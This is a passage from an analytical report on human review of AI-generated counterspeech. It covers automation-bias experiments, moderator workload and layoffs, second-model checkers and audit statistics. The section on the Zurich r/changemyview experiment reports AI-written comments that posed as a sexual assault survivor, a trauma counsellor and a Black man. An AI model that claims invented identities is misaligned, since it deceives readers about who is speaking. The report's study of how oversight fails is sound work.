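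Two experiments measured how wrong AI advice affected readers' judgments of medical scans. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the first, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the second, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI advice and once without. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly and, for brain scans on which the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, the share the nine readers rated unremarkable.

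| Readers | Mammograms, right advice | Mammograms, wrong advice | Brain scans, no AI advice | Brain scans, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

On the brain scans, wrong advice made inexperienced readers less accurate than they were without the AI. On their own, they rated most of these cases as unremarkable, but with the AI's false marks they did so in fewer than a quarter. The mammogram figures can't show whether wrong advice had the same effect, because correct advice may have raised the higher scores. Experience protected readers completely in one experiment and only partly in the other, though each brain-scan figure comes from just 30 readings.

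The largest experiment tested ordinary people on a dull task, which may be closer to approving hundreds of short replies. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors themselves. Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules of the task.

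Errors in counterspeech vary in the same way. A wrong month or a broken link is like a typing mistake. But reviewers would see what was wrong with the Polish draft that called Ukrainians "our workforce" only if they thought about what it implied, and such drafts are the reason to have human reviewers. Reviewers could therefore have a respectable average catch rate and still miss most of the errors that software also misses.

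Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of effort by requiring half of the workers to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers missed more errors but made fewer unnecessary corrections, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Starting with three correct figures rather than three wrong ones made no meaningful difference to later reviews. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a run of good drafts makes reviewers less careful, although three is a very short run.

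*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, points out that many experiments on automation bias recruited online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York, who used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* looked at such pilots more broadly and found low adoption and a near-universal need for edits.

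This is reassuring about experts who are free to ignore the machine and write their own message. A reviewer who has to clear a queue for a bot account has less freedom and probably less expertise. The doctors in the simulation were also experts doing a familiar task, but they missed most of the planted errors.

Suppose reviewers of counterspeech stop 30% of bad drafts, and review again loses a fifth of the benefit of good ones. If 5% of drafts are bad, review is worthwhile only if a bad reply does almost 13 times as much harm as a good one does good. If 31.7% are bad, as in the Polish trial, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times. Even reviewers who miss most bad drafts can be worth having if the system produces enough of them, but the operator should probably fix the system first.

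### Who does the reviewing

Reviewers differ in what they notice. NGO workers edited 68% of the drafts in the combined style, and fact-checkers edited 44%. The two groups read different drafts, so part of the gap may be chance, but there was a similar gap in the drafts that matched each group's own profession. Fact-checkers also kept the phrase "it's important to recognize" more often. Martone and colleagues suggest that they were less tired of it because they had seen it less often in their other drafts.

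Members of the targeted group may notice harms that neither profession sees. Obermaier and colleagues write that the minorities under attack best understand some kinds of hate, which classifiers may miss. Their knowledge can also help with replies. In Schmidt and Koch's experiment, outside raters rated the assisted replies higher for empathy, but some participants who identified with the targeted group found the stock empathy towards the poster inauthentic or dismissive. One participant objected to the phrase "I understand where you're coming from" by saying "No, I don't understand." A reviewer outside the group might well have approved the phrase because it sounded kind.

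But members of a group don't all want the same thing. Another participant worried that angry replies might make the targeted group look bad, and welcomed help with writing more gently. A single reviewer from each community would have blind spots too. Reviewing would also expose members of the targeted group to even more abuse, which is a serious harm. An operator could instead ask several members to help write the guidelines and check a sample of approved replies, and send only the doubtful drafts to a reviewer with relevant experience.

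### When review makes a bad system look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies still make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing the algorithm instead of defending it. When something goes wrong, that person tends to get the blame. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny.

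Applied to counterspeech, his argument suggests that a newspaper might accept a bot with a 31.7% error rate because a reviewer checks its drafts, even though it would never let the same bot post by itself. If the reviewer stops 30% of the bad drafts and approves all the good ones, about a quarter of the published replies will still be bad. An unreviewed system with a 5% error rate would do far less damage.

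The newer evidence, including the experiments above, supports Green on the first flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. None of these experiments tests whether promising review leads organisations to use worse systems. Green's conclusion is also compatible with keeping reviewers, as long as the operator has to show that they catch errors.

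### The comments that Zurich's researchers approved

The secret experiment on r/changemyview shows that a reviewer can read every word and still approve something seriously wrong. University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to programmer Simon Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. They posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Ding and colleagues note that some of these were counterspeech.

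Afterwards the researchers told the forum's moderators, "we manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful." Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) and the AI Incident Database both reproduce the message, but the researchers' own statement is the only evidence that they reviewed the comments.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that a program posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. If human reviewers read these comments before they were posted, they approved them. The wording may have been harmless, and a real survivor could have posted the same sentences without deceiving anyone. The comments deceived readers about who was speaking, so readers gave weight to experience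 that nobody had had. A reviewer who looks for insults and false statistics will not find that deception in the text.

Reviewers would have caught part of the problem if they had been told to reject any draft that claimed an identity or personal history for the model, such as ChatGPT's "I am a Muslim". But even with every invented biography removed, readers would still have believed that they were arguing with people. Only a label could have corrected that, and the researchers had ruled out disclosure because it would have made the study unfeasible. Reviewers therefore could not have fixed this by approving or rejecting individual comments.

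The reviewers were also the people who needed the comments posted. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, but that did not prevent the deception either. The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. The researchers' assurance that they had read everything fits Green's description well, because they used it to defend a practice that reading could not fix.

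### Making review more than a formality

Reviewers need enough time for the checks the operator assigns them. Thirty seconds may be enough to spot an insult, but checking a claim against its source can take minutes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, reports that mistakes in AI drafts can also take up doctors' time. More time does not guarantee an accurate review. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who took longer caught more errors once the researchers allowed for other differences, but they also saw more errors that were not there. A reviewer without a source to consult will mostly spend the extra minutes rereading.

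An operator can save time by having the reviewer judge the comment before the model drafts anything. The health system in New York instead generated drafts for every message, including the 80% that got no response, which gave staff more to read. In counterspeech, a polished reply may also suggest to the reviewer that the comment deserved one. A reviewer who sees only the comment, such as "You can't get an appointment since they put the refugees in the old school", still has to decide whether it deserves a reply.

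Reviewers have the authority to reject drafts only if they face no penalty for doing so and unread drafts stay unpublished. Rejecting a draft must also be as easy as approving it. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers will reject fewer drafts if they must write a replacement for each one. Reviewers also need a way to stop the whole system, or at least to reach someone who can, because rejecting individual comments could not have fixed the Zurich experiment.

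Planting test errors is the most direct way to measure *c*. The operator puts drafts with known faults into the queue, as Biro and colleagues did with four in 18, and counts how many the reviewer stops. The software must block any test draft that the reviewer approves. The tests should include replies to harmless comments, invented identities and subtle slights as well as wrong dates, with a separate score for each kind. Many tests are needed. A reviewer who stops 16 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 of 100, the range is 71% to 87%.

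Logged reasons show the operator what to fix. In Poland, they pointed to the classifier more than to GPT-4's writing. But requiring a reason only for rejections can backfire by making approval the easier choice. A short list of reasons to click for both decisions would avoid this. Logging approvals also lets a second person recheck a sample of them. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a similar practice in video moderation, where operators sample the labels that software accepted at the same rate as those that people assigned. If the second reader keeps finding bad replies among the approved ones, the operator can slow the queue, retrain the reviewer or stop posting.

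## Whether moderators are relieved, burdened or replaced

Operators who want a person to approve every draft will usually turn to their moderators, the paid or volunteer workers who enforce rules or guide discussion on a platform, forum or news site. Moderators already read hateful comments and know the rules. Hassan and Alikhani, among others, hope that generated replies will take pressure off moderators without replacing them. The effect on moderators depends largely on how much of their job is replying.

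### What remains when software writes the replies

The moderator of the regional newspaper's page spends most of her day deciding which comments stay up. She hides those that break the rules, bans people who keep breaking them and reviews the comments readers report. When a man asks why his comment has disappeared, she explains the decision or reverses it. If somebody writes that "a few of us should visit the old school on Saturday night", she saves a copy and calls her editor or the police. She replies in the threads if she has time left.

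A bot that answers the comment about refugees does none of this other work and may add to it. A reader whom the bot wrongly rebukes will complain to the newspaper, and someone has to answer the complaint. If one poster in five returns with more hate, as in the Reddit exchanges that Song, Perez and colleagues studied, fifty generated replies a day would give the moderator about ten more hateful comments.

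Counterspeech also suits only the milder part of what moderators see. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), former TikTok moderator Lynda Ouazar lists pornography, terrorism, the sexual exploitation of children, rape, self-harm and animal abuse among the things she saw. A platform has to remove such videos, so automating replies would spare moderators little of the material that is hardest to look at.

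### Moderators who reply in the thread

Some news organisations ask staff to join the discussion under their stories. In *Not Funny?* (2020), the communication researchers Marc Ziegele and Pablo Jost tested this approach in an online experiment in which a news outlet answered uncivil comments either factually or sarcastically. Factual answers made the discussion seem more reasonable, which made participants more willing to join in. Sarcastic answers entertained people but made the outlet and its stories seem less credible, and this discouraged participants from joining in. The joke about the goalkeeper might therefore do the newspaper more harm than it would do an anonymous volunteer.

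*Changing Deliberative Norms on News Organizations' Facebook Sites* (Stroud, Scacco and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on the Facebook page of a local American television station. On each of 70 political posts, a well-known political reporter replied to commenters, the station replied under its own name, or nobody replied. Comments became more civil when the reporter took part, but the station's replies did not have the same effect.

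This evidence comes from one station, where the problem was everyday rudeness more than hate speech. Still, a bot posting from the newspaper's account is more like the station's impersonal account than like a reporter whom viewers know. If people behave better because someone they recognise is reading, improving a model's writing cannot produce that effect. A reporter who checked the drafts and posted them under her own name might preserve it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

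### What reading abuse does to moderators

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*. More than a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress, and a quarter had low well-being. Moderators who saw distressing content more often also reported more distress and more secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms in people who witness harm to others. The link was weaker among those who had supportive colleagues and heard that their work mattered.

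A survey taken once can't establish that the content caused the distress. Moderators who already feel low may remember more of the content as disturbing, and poor pay or constant monitoring may also cause distress. The survey may also understate the harm, because the people who suffered most may have left the job.

Selena Scola, who moderated content for Facebook through a contractor, sued the company in California in 2018, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020 Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement covering more than 11,000 current and former moderators in four American states. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could receive more. The settlement ended the case before a court decided whether the work had caused the illnesses.

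Many of these moderators watched videos of extreme violence. Someone who approves counterspeech drafts mostly reads text, much of it insulting rather than gruesome, so her risk is probably smaller. But she reads it for hours at a time, and if the operator chose her because she belongs to a targeted group, much of what she reads is about people like her.

### Less writing, but no less reading

A moderator who writes a reply by hand reads the comment, thinks of an answer and types it. A model saves her the typing and some of the thinking, but she still has to read the comment to judge the draft. She may well read the comment twice, first to decide whether it deserves a reply and again to see whether the draft fits.

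The number of comments a moderator reads can change even more than the time she spends on each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper's readers report 40 comments a day and its moderator writes replies to ten of them. The newspaper then installs a system that searches every thread, flags 100 comments a day and drafts a reply to each. She no longer writes replies, but she reads 100 hateful or borderline comments instead of 40, plus 100 drafts. This may take less time than writing ten replies did, but if the link that Spence and colleagues found is causal, her distress could still rise.

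The operator can prevent this by limiting how many comments the system flags. That means giving up some of the extra replies that made automation attractive, and the people who pay for the system may be reluctant.

Generated counterspeech does relieve moderators in some ways. They no longer have to write the replies, and angry posters insult the bot instead of them. A moderator who watches the bot's notifications still reads the insults, but they are no longer about her. Someone who writes a good answer to a hateful comment has done something about it, though, and clicking "approve" may not give the same satisfaction.

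No published trial seems to have measured distress among people who approve generated counterspeech. An operator could measure this cheaply by giving moderators a short questionnaire before the system starts and again some weeks later, and by introducing the system in one team before another for comparison. Until then, the claim that generation relieves moderators rests mainly on the effort it saves. Automatic posting would spare moderators far more abuse than review does, so an operator who cares about their health has a reason to want less review.

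### Tools that blur, summarise or sort

Other researchers have tried to make reviewing itself less harmful. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishan of Google showed reviewers grey or blurred images during their normal work, then measured the speed and quality of their reviews and used a questionnaire to assess their mood. Grey images significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found it hard to work with fully blurred ones. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), online workers uncovered only the parts of a blurred image they needed to see. They saw less of the harmful content and worked as quickly and accurately as before. Facebook promised similar tools as part of its settlement, including black-and-white video and sound muted by default.

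These tools do little for moderators reviewing counterspeech. A moderator can recognise a weapon in a greyscale picture, but the harm in counterspeech is usually in the words, which she has to read to judge.

Obermaier and colleagues mention Instagram's Hidden Words, which filters out abusive comments so that people who have spoken up don't have to read them, and similar tools on YouTube and TikTok. A newspaper could filter the responses to its bot in the same way, but it would then need another way to notice threats, because the filter would hide those too.

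Obermaier and colleagues also suggest that language models can simplify hostile messages and point out the harmful parts. A summary such as "The commenter blames refugees for long waits at the medical practice" would spare the moderator from reading the hostile wording. It would also leave out "They take everything and give nothing back", which turns the complaint into a judgement on a whole group. To decide whether the comment deserved a reply, the moderator would have to trust the summary or open the original. If she relied on the summary, she would be less able to check the software, because she would see only a model's interpretation of the comment.

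Using classifiers to sort posts is easier to defend as a way of saving time. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) examined 540,000 labelled tweets from a single day in September 2022. None of the classifiers they tested was accurate enough to moderate hate on its own. Even GPT-5.1, a much newer model, had to flag a lot of other text to catch most of the hate. But the classifiers ranked hateful tweets well. About half of them were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so human moderators could start there.

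However, sorting the queue this way also makes it more unpleasant to read. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, a lower share than in the team's smaller sample for *HateDay*. If half of the hateful tweets are in the top 3.2%, they are about 16 times as common there as in the whole feed. In the top 0.5%, another 38% of the tweets were offensive but not hateful. A moderator who works through the list finds more hate per hour, which means she also reads more of it. Sorting reduces her exposure only if she can stop sooner, and her employer may prefer that she keep reading and find more.

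### What happened to moderators in 2025 and 2026

While researchers were asking how AI could support moderators, large platforms were employing fewer of them. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the European Union in the first half of 2024, according to Euronews (2024). In its report on the first half of 2026, it had 3,738, or 41% fewer, according to Social Media Today. The entire drop had happened by the end of 2025, and the latest figure is 64 higher than the previous one.

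That figure probably does not include the most recent cuts. In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, as Elton reports. In July 2026 another 300 jobs were at risk in Ireland, according to the Connaught Telegraph's *TikTok eyes 300 redundancies in Dublin* (2026). The company employs about 2,000 people there and moderates content for Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) put the net loss at about 300 workers, after counting 320 new posts. Neither newspaper gives the number of moderators among them.

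AI explains only part of these layoffs. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, and that the companies were moving some of the work elsewhere as well as relying more on AI. When a company moves a job to a cheaper country, a person still does it, but that person may know less about Irish or Spanish politics.

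In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, the firms that employ many of its moderators (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these vendors. People would still decide appeals over disabled accounts and handle reports to the police. Meta uses thousands of contractors and did not say how many would lose their jobs, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

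By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and the company expected that share to grow by the end of the year, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats. Hutchinson's headline overstates this plan by applying the figure to staff. Meta could carry out the plan and still keep more than a tenth of its moderators, because the remaining cases tend to take longer to review and some formats would change less.

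In November, a Meta employee told The Guardian that "skeleton teams" were now moderating content, and that some had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

#### Automated removal is not automated reply

All of these changes concern finding and removing content. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Elton reports that more than 97% of removals worldwide in the second quarter involved automated detection. A person may still decide whether to remove a video that software has detected, so the two percentages may measure different things.

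Other platforms' figures are harder to interpret. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, X marked nearly all its decisions from the second half of 2025 as manual, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports for the same period but classed none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. It is impossible to tell from these records how many decisions a person made.

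None of these companies presented its cuts as a step towards automated counterspeech. Meta does generate replies to users on a large scale, through a support assistant that helps them reset passwords, explains why a post was removed and tells them how to appeal. But the assistant answers users' questions about their own accounts and does not post uninvited replies in public arguments.

The spread of automated removal is therefore weak evidence that platforms will automate replies, but better evidence that any automated replies would be posted without human review. A company that no longer pays people to check most of its removals seems unlikely to hire them to approve its bot's replies unless a law or a scandal forces it to.

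### The employers' case and the workers' case

The employers' best argument is that software can look at the worst material so that people don't have to. Meta counts repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to technology. The journalist Charles Arthur, quoted by Heer, points out that critics of the industry are in an awkward position, because they object when moderation traumatises people and also when AI takes over and the jobs disappear. Many of those jobs were bad. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Sama, a contractor whose staff in Kenya moderated content for Meta, earned a reputation as a "sweatshop".

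Employers also promise more consistent decisions. People often disagree about hate speech, and Tonneau and colleagues' labellers agreed only moderately. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers, and hands over decisions only once the system has consistently done better than Meta's current methods. In a statement to The Guardian, Meta said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

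On those figures, the software would make 87 mistakes where people made 100. That average could include a large improvement on fake shops and a decline on political jokes in Amharic. The successes that Meta described in March concern scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, where a strange web address or a changed password reveals the offender. They do not include hate speech, where results would be most useful to see because it depends more on context and offers fewer such clues.

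Meta employees who spoke to The Guardian say that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they should leave up. One said that users now found it much harder to reach someone who could help with a complicated case. Another had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed. These employees have an interest in keeping human reviewers, just as Meta has an interest in praising its software, but their report that teams were disbanded is a factual claim rather than an opinion.

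Independent evidence supports the point about language. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested did especially badly in non-European languages. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't show how well they work in each language.

Workers now blame AI for poor moderation in small languages, but the earlier, larger workforce also moderated them badly. In 2024, when TikTok had far more moderators, none were dedicated to Irish or Maltese, and eight people covered Croatian and helped with Serbian. Tonneau and colleagues also simulated how much exposure to hate Twitter's reported moderators could have prevented in 2022 if software had sorted the tweets for them. The average across six languages was only about a quarter. English, French and German fared best, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have gone almost unmoderated.

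Their estimate also weakens the employers' argument that human moderation costs too much. With software sorting the tweets and moderators paid $20 an hour to make the decisions, the platform could have prevented 80% of exposure to English-language hate for about 1.3% of its annual revenue. The figure comes from one platform before these cuts, but it suggests that a large company can afford a good deal of human judgement.

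Handling mistakes also takes people. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' posts and accounts in the EU in two years, or nearly 70,000 a day. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. If this means that 0.8% of removals were wrong, the same rate in the first half of 2026 would have produced more than 800,000 wrongful removals. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* adds that automation can amplify human errors, because a bias in the training data affects a huge number of decisions before anybody can step in. The board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, so it has seen many such cases.

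A wrongful removal and a wrongful reply also need different remedies. Software can automatically restore a deleted video once an appeal succeeds. But if a bot has publicly called a man's complaint about doctors hateful, deleting the reply may not be enough, and someone who understands the thread should apologise to him.

Platforms would have the fewest people to review generated replies in languages with few speakers. TikTok had six moderators for Estonian in 2024. If it had promised to review every generated reply in Estonian, those six would have had to approve the drafts and answer the complaints on top of their existing work.

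## Cheaper forms of human control than reading every reply

Suppose a platform generates 10,000 replies a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each. Reading them all takes 167 hours a day, or about 28 six-hour shifts. If each person works five shifts a week, the platform needs about 39 reviewers to cover all seven days, before allowing for holidays and illness. At $20 an hour, reading costs about 33 cents a reply. Podolak and colleagues calculated that the newer GPT-4o would have cut their cost of generating a reply from about five cents to less than one. As generation gets cheaper, reading makes up more of the total cost, and operators have more reason to cut back on reading.

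### How long a reply can wait

Review also takes time. In the Polish data, four posts in five had collected at least 80% of their eventual views after 12 hours, but fewer than half had within five hours. A reply posted after two or three hours can therefore still reach a good part of the audience, while one posted the next morning has usually missed most of it. Comments on a newspaper's page may lose their audience faster, because readers move on when the next story appears.

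Infrequent searching delayed replies in Poland more than review did. The software searched every four hours during the day, so a post waited about two hours on average to be found, then at most 45 minutes for the reviewer. Searching every hour would have cut the average wait by 90 minutes, twice as much as abolishing review could have saved. An operator who finds review too slow should first check the rest of the system for delays.

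### What each shortcut lets through

Operators have several ways to use less human reading, and each leaves different people exposed to the errors.

| Control | What a person reads | Errors that get through | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence means posting | Whatever drafts the reviewer reaches in time | Every kind, when the queue is long | Anyone in a thread on a busy night |
| Pre-approved messages | Each message once | Replies to harmless comments, messages that don't fit | People the classifier wrongly flags |
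| Review of doubtful or sensitive cases | Drafts that software or a rule selects | Confident mistakes outside the rules | People whose jokes, slang or quotations the software misreads |
| A second model as checker | Nothing, or only the disagreements | Mistakes that both models make | Groups that both models misjudge |
| Random audits after posting | A sample of published replies | Nearly all individual errors | Everyone who gets a bad reply before the operator acts |
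| Private suggestion to a user | One draft, read by that user | Whatever the user overlooks | The user who posts it, and those who read it |

One passage of the Polish paper describes a window after which a draft is posted automatically unless a reviewer stops it. This amounts to full review as long as the reviewer keeps up. One person reading a draft a minute can handle 60 an hour. If a terror attack pushes the number to 240, three quarters go out unread, at a time when tempers are high and the news is unlike the classifier's training data. Dropping unread drafts instead costs no more in wages, but leaves some hateful comments unanswered.

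Operators can check pre-approved messages much more carefully than individual replies. A team could spend a full working day on each of 20 messages for about what it costs to review every reply for one day. On X, a fixed warning did better than the generated one, so operators don't necessarily lose effectiveness by using fixed messages. In Poland, fixed messages would have avoided the 34 drafts with false facts, unsuitable links or controversial wording, but not the 238 that answered harmless posts.

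An operator can reduce the harm from the remaining errors by choosing messages that are still reasonable when the classifier is wrong. A man who had only complained about waiting times would be puzzled by "Remember that the people you mention may be reading this", but he would be insulted by "Your racism isn't welcome here". However, fixed messages soon become familiar, and they can't include facts specific to the discussion, such as that two doctors left the practice in spring.

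Software can also offer its draft privately to a user who is already reading the thread and has agreed to receive suggestions. The user can post the draft, change it or ignore it. The operator doesn't have to pay reviewers, and the user may know the thread better than a reviewer would. However, the user receives any abuse that follows, is held responsible for any mistake, and is as prone to automation bias as a paid reviewer.

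The system could instead privately ask the poster whether he wants to rephrase his comment. A false positive would then annoy him in private rather than rebuke him in public, which is probably the mildest error in the table. But the target and bystanders would see no reply, so the operator would reach only one of the three audiences.

### Why confidence selects the wrong cases

Many operators would rather have people read only the drafts with low confidence scores. If reviewers read the lowest-scoring tenth of 10,000 drafts a day, the work takes 17 hours instead of 167. But if 500 of the drafts are bad and only half of those fall in that tenth, 250 bad replies will go out every day, even if reviewers catch every bad draft they read. The method works well only if the bad drafts are also the ones with low scores.

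Classifiers are often confident even when they misread a comment's context. A classifier's confidence reflects how strongly the text points to one label, given the examples it learned from, not how much of the situation is missing from the text. For example, a comment under the story about the old school might read, "Careful, the refugees have taken the goalkeeper's gloves too." This is a joke at the first commenter's expense if the new goalkeeper wrote it, but more of the same abuse if the first commenter's friend did. A model given only the words would assign the same label with the same confidence in both cases.

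Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group have taken back for their own use, show the same problem in real posts. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), annotators judged each post twice, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not. For two of the three slurs studied, they tended to call posts hateful less often when they assumed the author was a member. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), Chance and Chang tested eight language models and moderation systems on the same collection of 300 posts. None reliably matched the communities' judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Models newer than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, may do better, but they would still need information about who is speaking.

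*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) examined posts that classifiers had misjudged with high confidence. Most were ambiguous, and the hateful posts that the classifiers missed depended heavily on context or outside knowledge. Human review matters most for these posts, but a rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed them.

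Asking a model to supply missing context can create new errors. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier given generated background wrongly flagged 187 harmless posts that it had judged correctly without the background. This probably happened because the prompt asked the model to relate the background to possible hate speech, and the model invented some. The classifier also missed 158 hateful posts, many of them blunt ones that the added explanation made look more descriptive.

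An operator can instead select drafts by type. A reviewer might read every draft that makes a factual claim, mentions the police, speaks as a member of a group, or answers a comment containing a reclaimed slur. Such rules also catch confident mistakes, but they save less work. In the Polish trial, 398 of the 753 posted replies linked to an article, so a rule covering only replies with links would have sent more than half to a reviewer.

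### A second model, or a stricter prompt

A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models each misjudge 5% of comments, both are wrong about one comment in 400 when their errors are independent, but one in 20 when they misjudge the same comments.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found a good deal of overlap in the errors models make when identifying hate speech. They gave four current models 3,728 short test cases, many of which repeated the same sentence with a different group in it. Each model scored above 0.95 out of 1 on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless cases. Yet all four were wrong together 9.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. These shared errors clustered on abuse aimed at individuals, which the models tended to count as hate speech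 but the test's definition did not. A second model would therefore probably approve a reply that lectured someone about hating groups when they had only insulted a politician.

Two of the models also missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence as hateful when it named another group. If both the classifier and the checker had this fault, women would get less support from the bot and nobody would see why. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

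A different model might catch errors that the first model misses. When only the targeted group changed, Hy4 changed its verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentences and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on only 0.9%, although MiniMax had the lowest overall accuracy of the four models. An operator should therefore choose a checker based on which of the first model's errors it catches, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

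Instructing the model to be careful takes even less effort. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested how such an instruction affects counterspeech. They had Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, answer 227 hateful arguments from a white supremacist forum, with and without a safety instruction. The instruction told the model to answer with care, respect and truth and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. Seventeen volunteers then rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5.

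Replies written without the instruction scored 3.38 for cogency (the amount and logic of their supporting arguments), compared with 3.04 for replies written with it (*p* = 0.017). The volunteers found both kinds about equally suitable in style, and OpenAI's moderation software rated them almost equally safe, at 0.985 and 0.989 out of 1. With the instruction, the model was less likely to answer the argument and more likely to denounce the comment and call for a fairer society.

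The instruction lowered cogency most when the prompt gave no advice on what to attack, from 3.53 to 2.78. When the prompt named the stereotype behind the comment, cogency fell only from 3.48 to 3.27. These groups were small, averaging about 36 ratings each, but the results suggest that an operator can keep the instruction and recover much of the lost cogency by telling the model which idea to answer.

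The researchers chose this version of Mistral because it had so little built-in safety that it gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 test prompts. The experiment therefore tested a few sentences in a prompt, and provides less evidence about the safety training in current commercial models. Bonaldi and colleagues don't recommend removing guardrails, and they want people to check the replies either way. Their results give an operator little reason to replace human review with a safety instruction. The instruction hardly changed the measured safety, and it made the replies emptier, which a filter for offensive language cannot detect.

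### What a clean audit proves

In a random audit, software posts everything and a person reads a sample afterwards. Suppose an auditor reads 300 of the day's 10,000 replies, which takes five hours, and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all the replies were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 replies a day, that still allows up to 100 bad ones. A handy approximation is to divide three by the size of the clean sample. To get the limit down to 0.1%, or ten bad replies a day, the auditor would need about 3,000 replies without a fault, and 50 hours to read them.

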